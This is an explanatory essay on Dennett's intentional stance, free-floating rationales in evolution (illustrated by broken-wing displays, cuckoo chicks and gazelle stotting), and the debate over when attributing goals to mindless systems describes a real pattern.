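# Free-floating rationales and when to attribute goals to mindless systems

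## Three ways of predicting what a system will do

The intentional stance is a method of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) described it in 1971 alongside two simpler methods, one based on a thing's physical make-up and the other on its design. He also argued that evolution produces traits for reasons that no organism, gene or designer ever had in mind, and he called these reasons free-floating rationales. Both ideas bear on the common practice of attributing goals to mindless things. Biologists write that a gene "wants" to spread, and commentators that a market "wants" lower interest rates, although neither has a mind.

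### The chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could start with the physical state of every component and the energy added by each keystroke, then use the laws of nature to trace the effects through the circuits until the computer printed its reply. This is prediction from the physical stance. It requires no knowledge of chess and would always work in principle, but in practice there would be too many variables to calculate. Dennett called the attempt "a pointless and herculean labor". People do take the physical stance towards computers, but mostly when one obvious physical fact settles the matter, such as the machine being unplugged or having flood water inside.

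A player who has a copy of the program can skip nearly all of that work. She follows the instructions and predicts that the computer will carry them out, whatever it is made of. She is taking the design stance, which means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it does what its designers meant it to do or, for a living thing, what past selection shaped it to do. She can work at several levels of detail, where the smallest parts she considers are the routines that generate and test strategies, the units that multiply and divide, or the individual transistors. At each level she assumes that every part works properly.

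Most everyday predictions about appliances are of this kind. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981, reprinted as chapter 2 of *The Intentional Stance*, 1987) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But the prediction holds only while the clock works. If somebody pumps it full of liquid helium, its design no longer settles whether it will ring, and we have to use physics to predict it.

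By 1971, in Dennett's view, the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent could still look for the machine's best move and expect it to play that. This is the intentional stance. It still assumes that the machine is in working order, but also that it is designed well enough to choose good moves. The player has to know the rules and the position, the computer's goals and their relative weight (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), and what information the computer has, including any misinformation. She doesn't need to know anything about its circuits or code.

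Even an inexact prediction saves a lot of work. Dennett pointed out that a typical position allows a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. A player who can't tell which of these the opponent will choose can still rule out the rest.

Intentional predictions are also the least reliable of the three. The player may misjudge the computer's goals or information, or the position may have no single best move. She may also be worse at chess than the machine and miss the move it will find. This last problem matters more today than it did in 1971, because the best programs now beat every human player. A grandmaster can be nearly certain that the program will win and still fail to predict how. Finally, a flaw in the program may cause a blunder that reasoning about good chess would not predict. A programmer who knows about the flaw can predict the blunder from the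 design stance, but predicting a blunder caused by a burnt-out component requires the physical stance.

In Dennett's account, the computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, the engineer who wants to improve the machine takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance. One person can move between all three without contradiction, since the choice is practical. Someone who refuses to treat the computer as rational makes no logical mistake, but will lose to it. Dennett also thought the player doesn't have to decide first whether the computer really has beliefs, because her calculation comes out the same whether she calls them beliefs or "belief-analogues". This leaves open what would make attributing goals more than a manner of speaking.

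### The recipe for the intentional stance

*True Believers* turned the chess player's method into a general procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out, on the same grounds, what desires it ought to have.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

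Dennett added that the reasoning in the last step yields a definite answer in many cases but not all. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe and want, rather than looking inside it for beliefs. She assumes it believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available, and that it has the desires something of its kind needs, which for people start with survival, food and the absence of pain. She begins by assuming perfect rationality and lowers her estimate as she finds mistakes.

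A mouse sees a cat waiting at the hole on its left and a piece of cheese at the hole on its right. It ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are there, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive. So we can predict that it will go right, without having studied mice in mazes.

Dennett used a thought experiment to argue, against the behaviourist psychology of B. F. Skinner, that talk of beliefs and desires adds something to a record of what mice usually do. A trainer teaches a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food, and then moves the bar an inch further away, just out of reach. If the mouse has learned a sequence of bodily movements, it will take its four steps and jab its nose into the air. If it wants the food and believes that pressing the bar brings it, it will take a fifth step. Both descriptions fit everything that happened in training,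 and they predict different behaviour only when the circumstances change.

A behaviourist can repair the first description by saying that the mouse has learned to produce an effect, the bar going down, and this version also predicts the fifth step. Dennett used a second case to challenge it. A man has learned, through rewards, to press the button under the longer of two pictures. He then sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two lines look longer than it is. If he has learned to produce the effect of choosing the longer line, the illusion should not affect his choice, but he will probably choose the line he believes is longer. Dennett reported no data for either case, and a behaviourist could revise the description again, but each revision brings it closer to an account of what the subject wants and how things seem to him.

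The recipe works less well when a creature draws obvious conclusions on some subjects but not on others, because the predictor has to note each exception. As the exceptions accumulate, she ends up predicting from the creature's design and no longer assumes that it is rational. Dennett thought that scientists should move toward predicting from design anyway, because the intentional stance assumes the intelligence that psychology has to explain. For example, he forecast that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians would say that seven times five is thirty-five. This forecast is very safe, but it doesn't explain how a brain multiplies. Similarly, predicting a system's behaviour well from an attributed goal does not show what mechanism inside the system produces that behaviour.

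### Natural selection

The chess computer plays well because programmers designed it to. Dennett needed another reason to expect good design in mice, or in the unfamiliar creatures of a distant planet, and he found it in natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace discovered independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1978 version, which has three conditions: individuals of a species differ from one another, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. In one of Darwin's own examples, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and raise more cubs, which inherit the long legs, so the trait spreads through the population. Many rounds of this can turn a light-sensitive patch of skin into an eye. No step involves foresight. New variation comes from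 mutations, which the school curriculum supplement *Evolution and Medicine* describes as "random with respect to the needs of the organism", and the environment only lets some variants reproduce more than others. *Teleonomy* (Dresow and Love, 2023) recounts that before Darwin, the theologian William Paley had argued that only an intelligent creator could account for the appearance of purpose in nature. Natural selection accounts for it without one, and in that sense it is a mindless designer, a process that produces well-fitted things without foresight or understanding.

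In 1971 Dennett relied heavily on this process, writing of an assumption of optimal design "grounded in faith in natural selection". The theory supports a weaker assumption, because selection can favour only the variants that arise. It tends to leave organisms better equipped than their rivals were, but they may still fall well short of the best possible design. That is often enough for the method to predict what a mouse will do, but it doesn't guarantee success in any particular case.

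### What the heart does and what it is for

Something produced by selection can look purposeful without having a purpose in mind. The heart, the standard example, pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025), the pumping of ancestral hearts kept their owners alive long enough to reproduce, while the thumping contributed nothing. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, the effect of a trait that explains, through past selection, why the trait is there. Doctors can use the sound to diagnose disease, but that usefulness is accidental, like the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses, which is the stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996).

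A teleological explanation, from the Greek *telos* (goal or purpose), explains a thing by what it is for. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later interpreted "because" in terms of the history of natural selection. Their version can explain why a heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning, even though one that beats too softly to hear may be working perfectly, since hearts are for pumping and not for making sound.

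Some philosophers, such as Robert Cummins, define a part's function as whatever it now contributes to some capacity of the whole, regardless of its history. On his account, a heart too damaged to pump enough blood lacks the function rather than malfunctioning. Critics of the historical account point out that William Harvey identified the heart's function in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had heard of natural selection. These are good reasons to think that biologists use the word "function" in more than one sense, but the selected function still answers the narrower question of why the trait exists.

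1000-Word Philosophy raises a sharper objection. A living person's heart is supposed to have the goal of pumping that person's blood, but selection acted on hearts that pumped the blood of ancestors, and it is unclear how that history could give this heart its goal. The objection has force against anyone who thinks a selected function is a goal of the individual heart. But the claim about selection only explains why hearts of this kind exist, without attributing a goal to any of them.

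A system has an aim in the full sense when something in it represents a goal that guides what it does. *Function and Teleology* compares the heart with windscreen wipers, which are on a car because they can clear water from the glass. Manufacturers fitted the wipers because they wanted dry windscreens, so the goal belonged to the manufacturers rather than the wipers. The heart has no manufacturer, and although a surgeon or patient may want it to keep pumping, the heart itself has no goal. Distinguishing function from represented goals removes one of the complaints about teleology that the biologist Ernst Mayr listed in 1988, that it attributes "the action of mind where there is none". Saying that the heart is for pumping makes a claim about history and does not attribute a mind to anything.

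Treating a heart as an agent adds little, because we can already predict nearly everything it will do from the design stance. Other cases are less clear. Dennett advised growers in places with late spring storms to plant apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring", and he recalled an electrician who protected a water pump on the principle that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Apple trees and lightning have no mind, but the advice may still be sound. A bee colony or a company contains many minds, but apparently no single one that could want what people say the whole wants. When does describing such a system as wanting something help predict how it will respond to changed circumstances better than a plainer description would?

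## Free-floating rationales: reasons that nobody represents

Animals often behave in ways that make excellent sense, although they are unlikely to have worked out the reasons themselves. *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (Dennett, 1983) recommended the intentional stance to ethologists, who study animal behaviour, as a provisional way of describing what animals do before anyone knows how their brains do it. It also introduced the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason why a trait or practice exists that nobody need ever have represented. To represent a reason is to have something in the mind that stands for it and can guide what one does. A biologist who works out the reason for a trait does represent it, but it was already the reason before she worked it out.

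### The broken wing

Many ground-nesting birds, including species that are only distantly related, pretend to have a broken wing when a predator approaches the nest. The predator follows the parent and moves away from the chicks. If the bird were deceiving the predator as a person might, it would have to reason roughly like this:

1. My chicks are helpless if a predator finds them.
2. This predator will probably find them soon unless something distracts it.
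3. It would like to eat me, so I could be the distraction.
4. But it will chase me only if it thinks it can catch me.
5. It would think so if it saw signs that I couldn't fly.
6. So I should act as if my wing were broken.

Dennett got the idea of an imaginary soliloquy from the biologist Richard Dawkins. The reasoning is good, but steps 4 and 5 would require a bird to have beliefs about what the predator believes and about how to change those beliefs. Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons this way. He suggested that a more realistic bird would see the predator and feel a sudden urge to do "that silly broken-wing dance".

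If the display is only a reflex, we would stop crediting the bird with the reasoning, but the display would still have evolved because it deceives predators. Dennett asked who had recognised this rationale if the birds and their ancestors had not. He answered "Mother Nature herself", then added, "That is to say: nobody." In such cases, he wrote, "we pass the rationale from the individual to the evolving genotype", meaning the inherited make-up that selection has shaped over generations. He required that the clever behaviour be no coincidence, so there would be no rationale to pass on if a bird once stumbled and happened to lead a fox away.

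Whether the bird has the reasoning or only the reflex affects what we should predict it will do. A bird that understood the trick wouldn't perform for a predator that was looking the other way, and it would try something else if the predator turned back towards the nest, while a bird with a simple reflex would carry on. Even a flexible display doesn't prove that the bird understands, because selection could have built in a rule such as "go back and start again if the predator loses interest". A better test is to put the bird in circumstances its ancestors never met, since selection cannot have produced a separate response to each of them.

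The rationale of the genotype, by contrast, yields predictions about whole species. Dennett's example was the eye-like spots on the wings of moths and butterflies. Nobody thinks the insects came up with this disguise. But where bats are the only predators, we should not expect moths to have eye spots, because bats can't see them well. A blog post, *Nature's Mind* (2005), sensibly adds the condition that the moths must have evolved in such a place. Moths whose ancestors lived among birds might keep their spots for many generations after the birds had gone.

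We can't use a rationale to predict that a useful trait will appear. Dennett (1993) made this point in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, using the example of snails with a parasite that castrates them. A critic had claimed that principles of optimal design predict that the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett replied that they either will or won't. The snails may die out and take the parasite with them, or the parasite may go on exploiting them indefinitely. In his words, there are "no guarantees, only the rationales of hindsight". But once a trait has evolved, we can use its rationale to work out where to expect it and which of its details should matter.

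### Ants, cuckoos and gazelles

Reasons that nobody ever had in mind are easy to invent, and the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked their colleagues' confidence in them. For any particular trait, a biologist has to ask whether the animal understands what it is doing and whether the supposed benefit made the trait spread, and these questions need different evidence.

Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest. According to *Nature's Mind*, they are reacting to oleic acid, a chemical that decaying ants release, and have no concept of death or hygiene. If so, they should also carry out a live ant that smells of oleic acid and ignore a corpse that doesn't. This result would show that the ants don't represent the rationale, but it would leave open whether the habit evolved for hygiene. A biologist could stop some colonies from removing their dead and see whether disease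 then kills more ants, but that would measure only a present benefit. Comparing related species would give better evidence about why the habit evolved, because if it evolved for hygiene, it should be strongest where corpses have long been most dangerous, for example in species that occupy the same nest for years.

*Nature's Mind* makes the bolder claim that if dead ants had released a different chemical, the habit would have evolved in response to that one. A reader objected in the comments that the ants would more likely have used a different strategy. Neither offered evidence, but the reader's doubt is reasonable. The rationale implies that ants gain by keeping the dead away from the living, and they could also do this by moving their nest or sealing off the corpses.

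Soon after it hatches, a cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest. In Dennett's account, the rationale is obvious, since those eggs contain rivals for the foster parents' attention, but the chick surely has no inkling of it, having had no chance to learn what a rival is. If the chick also pushes out other egg-sized objects, that would be further evidence that it doesn't know what the pushing is for. An experimenter could test the evolutionary explanation by returning the hosts' chicks to the nest and measuring whether the cuckoo gets less food and grows more slowly. If it does just as well with them there, that would cast doubt on the explanation. If the explanation is right, the habit should also be rarer in parasitic species whose chicks lose little by sharing a nest.

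Gazelles present a harder case, because several rationales seem plausible. When a predator appears, a gazelle may leap high in the air with stiff legs, which biologists call stotting. This seems to waste time it could use to run away. Stotting may show the predator that the gazelle is too fit to be worth chasing, warn the herd, or give the gazelle a better view. If it discourages predators, a gazelle on its own should still stot, fit gazelles should stot more than weak ones, and predators should prefer to chase those that stot least. This account also requires that weak gazelles can't easily fake a good performance, or predators would gain nothing by watching for it. If stotting warns the herd, a gazelle on its own has no reason to do it. If it improves the view, gazelles should stot more in long grass. All three accounts predict that stotting gazelles will often escape, so observing this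 would not be enough to choose between them.

### "How come" and "what for"

Dennett's 2014 essay *The Evolution of Reasons* distinguishes two questions that English speakers conflate when they ask why. "How come?" asks what process produced something, and "what for?" asks what its purpose is. A biologist might discover that the cuckoo chick heaves at anything that touches its back. That would explain how come the eggs go over the edge, and it would be compatible with the claim about rivals, which explains what the heaving is for.

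Dennett held that the lifeless world had causes but no purposes, and that natural selection "starts with how come and arrives at what for". Rouse recounts the steps in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, a reply to the essay. The early Earth already had repeating processes, such as tides, seasons and chemical cycles. Membranes then protected some chemical cycles from disruption, and some of the resulting things lasted longer or reproduced better than others. From then on, in Dennett's view, there were reasons why their parts were shaped as they were, though nothing could yet think of a reason.

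Dennett calls what such things can do "competence without comprehension". *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) takes its title from Robert MacKenzie, a critic who in 1868 described Darwin's theory as claiming that one can make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. MacKenzie thought this absurd, but Dennett thought it was correct and compared it with the mathematician Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

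Dennett's favourite illustration compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. In an interview that the Genetic Literacy Project republished, he pointed out how similar they look. Gaudí planned his church and directed the work, whereas no termite has a plan of the mound. There are reasons for the shape of both structures, but only Gaudí had reasons in mind. The finished structures don't reveal this difference, but it would show if the builders had to make something quite new. Gaudí could have changed his drawings and told his masons why, which termites couldn't do because they have no drawings.

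### What a free-floating rationale is not

An agent has a reason when it represents that reason and acts on it. *Nature's Mind* proposes that an animal can have reasons only if it can separate its picture of how things are from its urge to respond, so that it can work out how to get what it wants. It also warns against assuming that an animal has no reasons merely because it doesn't know the biological reason for its behavior. For example, people who have sex without any thought of children still act for reasons of their own.

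Something can have a reason without being able to state it. A bird that had really worked out how to fool a fox would have a reason for what it did, but it couldn't tell us what the reason was. People can state their reasons, but those may not be the ones they acted on.

A trait can have benefits that are not part of its rationale, such as the usefulness of heart sounds to doctors. If the broken-wing display also warmed the bird's muscles on a cold morning, the warming would be part of the display's rationale only if it had affected which birds left descendants.

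The concept closest to a free-floating rationale is the selected function, which for the display is drawing predators away. The rationale adds why this effect was beneficial in those circumstances: the chicks couldn't escape, the predator also liked to eat adult birds, and it preferred prey that looked easy to catch. These facts let us predict where else the display should evolve. Dennett's term can also cover a human custom that serves a purpose nobody has noticed, whereas a selected function needs a history of selection.

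### How much understanding to assume

Whether a rationale is free-floating is much harder to tell for chimpanzees and other clever animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that if chimpanzees' social behavior resembles ours, the simplest assumption is that similar psychological processes produce it. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) agreed that this assumption is the simplest but advised against making it. He argued that competence without comprehension is so common in nature that researchers should assume an animal lacks human-level comprehension until evidence shows otherwise.

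Clatterbuck agreed with part of this caution, finding that Darwin had credited animals with too much mental power. But she also thought that he had expected too much from simple learning by association. Dennett had ranked minds in steps, from creatures that learn by trial and error to creatures that test an action in their heads before trying it, and then to humans, who think with the help of language and culture. Clatterbuck objected that it isn't obvious how adjusting traits that animals already had could produce abilities as new as ours. Dennett conceded that he had "skimped" on how evolution got from one step to the next.

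He offered the rat as an intermediate case. After falling ill just once from eating something with a distinctive smell, a rat may avoid that smell from then on. This gives it some of the advantage of a creature that thinks before it acts, but false associations easily fool it. The rat has "a cheap substitute" for a model of the world that it understands. So comprehension comes in degrees, and Dennett's rule is best read as advice about where to begin. De Waal's assumption still has some force for chimpanzees, our close relatives, but much less for ants.

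### Whether the idea is redundant

The scholar William Benzon accepted nearly everything Dennett said about the broken-wing display except the need for a special term. In *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015), Benzon argued that the world contains a pattern of interaction between parents, chicks and predators, and that the rationale is an idea in the minds of people who notice it. He objected that saying the rationale itself floats free in the world treats this idea as a thing. In a second post, *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (2015), he called free-floating rationales "redundant" because, once a biologist has explained what everyone involved gains and loses from the display, adding a rationale makes nothing more predictable.

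Dennett answered the first complaint by writing that free-floating rationales are no more ghostly than centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists to calculate them. Rouse mentions another of Dennett's comparisons, in which a view can be lovely even if nobody has ever seen it, but a person can't be a suspect unless somebody suspects them. On this reading, a rationale is like the loveliness of the view. We need human reasoning to understand it, but it doesn't depend on anyone having done that reasoning.

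The charge of redundancy is harder to answer. The best reply is that a bare history of selection explains little. Even with a complete record of every ancestral bird's hatching, meals and death, we would still have to work out which facts mattered. The rationale identifies those facts, so we can use it to infer what would have happened if they had been different. For instance, the display would not have spread if the predators had been unable to see it.

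This reply works against someone who offers only the record, but not against Benzon, because his account of costs and benefits picks out the same facts. von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, makes the related point that attributing beliefs to Mother Nature doesn't help explain what selection produces. To predict where moths will have eye spots, we need to know what the spots do to predators and which predators hunt there, and we can reason from those facts within the design stance. A free-floating rationale therefore summarises a good adaptive explanation without adding any predictions. The summary is still useful because it reminds us that the reason for a behaviour may not be the animal's own. Benzon himself thought that soliloquies help biologists spot patterns, perhaps because they put our skill at understanding other people to a new use.

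### Reasons that people give and ask for

Rouse, a philosopher at Wesleyan University, agrees that living things have purposes and that evolutionary explanations can describe real patterns, but he denies that this gives other organisms distinct reasons for what they do. He thinks Dennett has merged three kinds of reasons. "Reasons why" explain what happens, as chemistry explains why molecules form bonds. "Reasons for" justify something, as the threat to a chess piece justifies moving it. "Reasons to" are what is at stake, such as winning the game and whatever winning means to the player.

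Rouse argues that organisms other than humans have only one thing at stake, the continuation of their own life and lineage, and that it makes no difference how they achieve it. A bird's display can fail to save its chicks, but nobody can ask the bird to justify it. People take part in many activities whose goals can conflict, such as work, family life, science and politics. Language lets us say what we are doing and why, and lets others object that the action interferes with something else that matters. We can then defend the action, change it or give it up.

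Rouse also points out that an evolutionary explanation often applies to a population but not to any of its members. One copy of a certain gene variant protects people against malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. This explains why the variant persists where malaria is common, but it gives no individual a reason to have two copies. Dennett can accept this example, since he had already moved the rationale from the individual to the evolving genotype. But the example means we can't always translate such a rationale back into a soliloquy for a single animal.

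Even where a soliloquy is possible, its wording may be more exact than the facts allow. Rouse describes a dispute about prairie dogs, which sometimes dive into their burrows at the shadow of a child's kite. The philosopher Robert Cummins said the animal mistakes the kite for a predator. Another philosopher, John Haugeland, replied that we could equally well say prairie dogs are easily spooked. Dennett thought that when two such interpretations are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right. Here, both lead us to expect that prairie dogs will dive when a hawk flies over, and sometimes when a kite does.

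## When an attributed goal describes a real pattern

One correct prediction is not enough to show that a thing has goals, because by that standard everything would have them. In *True Believers*, Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern were rational, believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would keep still, and it does. But unlike prairie dogs, the lectern does nothing that needs explaining.

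Dennett answered that attributing a belief and a desire to the lectern gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew it would stay put, and we chose the belief and desire to fit. The attribution also fails when somebody moves the lectern, because a lectern that wanted to be in its old place should resist or come back. We could say instead that it wants to be wherever people put it, but then we would again be fitting the goal to what we had just seen.

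People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective matter and doesn't depend on the observer's ignorance. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone, and asked whether we would have no beliefs from their point of view. Dennett replied that the Martians could watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and calculate every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but still miss something about the market. It would have responded in the same way if he had placed the order with quite different movements, or if another broker had placed it. This is true whether or not the Martians notice it.

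### Compressing a frame of dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used a much simpler case to explain what it means for a pattern to exist. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars. A computer then added random noise, more to some frames than to others. The bars are obvious in the cleanest frame and invisible in the noisiest.

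One way to send someone a frame is to give the colour of each dot in turn. This takes 900 bits, one for each dot, and works for any frame. A shorter message might give the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett drew on this for his own definition, by which a real pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

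He didn't calculate the lengths, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose noise turns some dots the wrong colour, and the message uses 60 bits to state the rule and the number of wrong dots, then lists those dots. Identifying one dot among 900 takes 10 bits, since ten binary digits can distinguish 1,024 things. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the list has nine entries and the whole message takes 60 + 90 = 150 bits, a sixth of the 900 needed to send every dot. If 25% are wrong, the list has 225 entries and the message takes 60 + 2,250 = 2,310 bits, far more than 900.

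That would be awkward, because Dennett counted the bars in a frame with 25% noise as a real pattern. A more compact code makes the message shorter. The sender and receiver can agree on a numbering of all the ways to choose 225 dots from 900, so the sender only has to give the number of the arrangement that occurred. There are about 2<sup>725</sup> arrangements, so this number takes about 725 bits and the whole message takes 785.

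| Wrong dots | Rule plus plain list | Rule plus compact code | Dot by dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 150 bits | 130 bits | 900 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,310 bits | 785 bits | 900 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,560 bits | 955 bits | 900 bits |

When half the dots are wrong, the rule predicts each dot no better than a coin toss, so stating it wastes bits. Before that point, the saving shrinks gradually as errors increase. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a similar demonstration by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, using six increasingly noisy images of 65 kilobytes each. Compression reduces the cleanest image to 1 kilobyte and the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58 kilobytes, but does not shrink the last.

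The sender could cheat by calling one of the frames "F" and transmitting a single letter, but this works only if the receiver already knows what F looks like. Dennett pointed out that a system with a name for every possible frame would need names as long as 900 bits. The lectern's supposed desire has the same fault, since it seems to describe the lectern's behaviour briefly only because we looked at the behaviour first.

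The same data can also contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the colour of the next dot. Jones follows the simple rule for the bars and allows for a lot of noise. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes, but each prediction takes him much more work. Brown says his pattern is the real one. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his cruder method lets him place more bets. In Dennett's view both patterns are real, and which one to use depends on how quickly the bettor has to decide and how much a mistake costs.

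### Gliders and a giant chess player

Printed dots don't do anything, so Dennett turned next to the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of square cells. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonals. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule to every cell can predict the grid's whole future without error.

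Some arrangements of cells hold together as they change. A glider consists of five cells that return to their original shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. We could find its position after 400 ticks by applying the rule at each tick to the 25 cells in and around it, which takes 10,000 applications. Or we could divide 400 by 4 and move the glider 100 cells along the diagonal. The shortcut works only if nothing gets in the way. Stray debris may break the glider, and an arrangement called an eater can consume it in four ticks and then repair itself. The cell-by-cell method would predict these collisions too, but it takes far more computation, so we accept some errors from the shortcut.

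The glider's motion is a real pattern, but it gives us no reason to attribute a goal to the glider. Something that wanted to reach the far corner would go around an eater, but a glider runs straight into it. So "it moves diagonally unless something hits it" predicts the glider's path better than "it wants to get to the corner", and is no more complicated.

The situation changes when the cells form a chess player. Gliders and eaters can in principle make up a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, including one that plays chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside it would take about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Predicting the machine's next chess move cell by cell would require tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands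 of ticks. Dennett observed that someone who knew how the cells encoded the game could instead predict the move by looking for White's best one, as with any chess computer. The machine might play a different move, or debris might wreck it, but she could make predictions even about positions it had never faced.

### Between Fodor and Churchland

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes Dennett's earlier description of beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action. This is instrumentalism, the view that talk of beliefs is a tool that can be useful even if it isn't literally true. Dennett later called his position "mild realism" in *Real Patterns* and placed it between two stronger ones.

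The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour also exists in their brains, as sentences in an inner code. On this view, behaviour is untidy because noise obscures a tidy inner process, much as noise obscured the bars in the frames. Dennett answered with a second set of frames, which started as black dots clustered loosely around five positions. A program then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line at random and gave all three the majority colour. Bars with sharp edges gradually appeared, although no step drew a bar. In the same way, people may behave as if they had definite beliefs without having matching sentences in their heads.

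The philosopher Paul Churchland denied that beliefs exist. He agreed that everyday talk about them predicts behaviour very well, but expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that we would abandon the old one. Dennett called this a hunch. A complete description of the brain would surely predict more, but if it were nearly as long as a neuron-by-neuron record, it would be too cumbersome to use. That difficulty shows only that people would keep talking about beliefs, which Churchland could accept. The betting example is a better argument against him, because Jones kept winning his bets even after Brown discovered order in the noise.

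Mild realism is also why Dennett thought no further fact could settle the dispute about the prairie dogs. He thought the same could be true where far more is at stake. Two people who know Ella well might predict her behaviour equally reliably for many years and still disagree about whether she will take her own life.

### How much interpretation a pattern needs

Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, objects that it is unclear how far this account is committed to realism. Dennett himself declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism or instrumentalism. One of Dennett's examples, which Stich discusses, shows why the question matters. Two robots, Ruth and Sally, do whatever a woman called Mary would do. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's, whereas Sally's program gets the same results by a quite different method. When we take the intentional stance, we attribute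 the same beliefs to all three. Doing so lets us describe their behaviour briefly, but it is hard to say what else, if anything, it commits us to.

Millhouse proposes that we also ask how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short computer program should be able to interpret the system faithfully. According to Geometry Matters, he argues that interpretations are simpler when the physical states that count as the same in the model are similar to one another and different from the rest. Someone could read a game of chess into the ripples on a pond, for example, but she would need a codebook with a separate entry for nearly every ripple, so the game would come from the codebook.

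The Santa Fe Institute illustrates the danger with an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that matched thinking about other people's perspectives. The researchers wanted to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data. Millhouse's requirement improves on the original definition because it takes the work of interpretation into account. It doesn't set a precise point at which a pattern stops being real, because interpretations vary in complexity.

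McAllister (2026) raises a more radical objection in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*. Any set of measurements equals any pattern we choose plus a remainder, so we can divide it into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways. Scientists often find several useful patterns in the same data. For example, the sea is higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates, and about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies from place to place. McAllister concludes that if any pattern corresponds to a structure in the world, every pattern does.

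McAllister also rejects a stricter definition by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who count a pattern as real only if no more economical pattern supports the same predictions. He thinks this leaves only one real pattern in each data set, and only for the sake of convenience. He adds that how well a pattern compresses data depends partly on the noise in the data. The pattern produced by a real cause may give the shortest description of one experiment's results, but a meaningless pattern may give a shorter one in the next experiment because the noise is different.

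This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer the structure of the world from a list of compressible patterns. It matters less to someone choosing between a goal and a plainer description, who only needs to know which predicts better. McAllister accepts that a pattern can fit new data worse than old data, but denies that this makes it less real. His point about accidents is a good reason to compare descriptions in more than one set of circumstances.

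### Bennett's unity condition

A useful pattern may have nothing to do with goals, as the glider shows. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposed what he called the unity condition, which allows us to explain behaviour by a goal only when the goal unifies responses that no single mechanism unifies.

A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This may well get it food, but a single link between a stimulus and a movement accounts for everything it does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. A second animal runs, swims, climbs or kills, depending on what it smells, hears or sees. In all these situations the animal can do something to get food, and usually does, but no single sensation or movement is common to them all. Bennett thought that this pattern entitles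 us to say that the animal wants food, and to predict that it will go after a rabbit "somehow".

The condition also helps us decide which goal to attribute. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and occasionally at windblown bits of bark. It might want flies and sometimes make mistakes, or it might want anything small and dark. Bennett would look at the rest of its behaviour. If it catches flies in other ways too, but ignores every other chance to eat bark, it probably wants flies.

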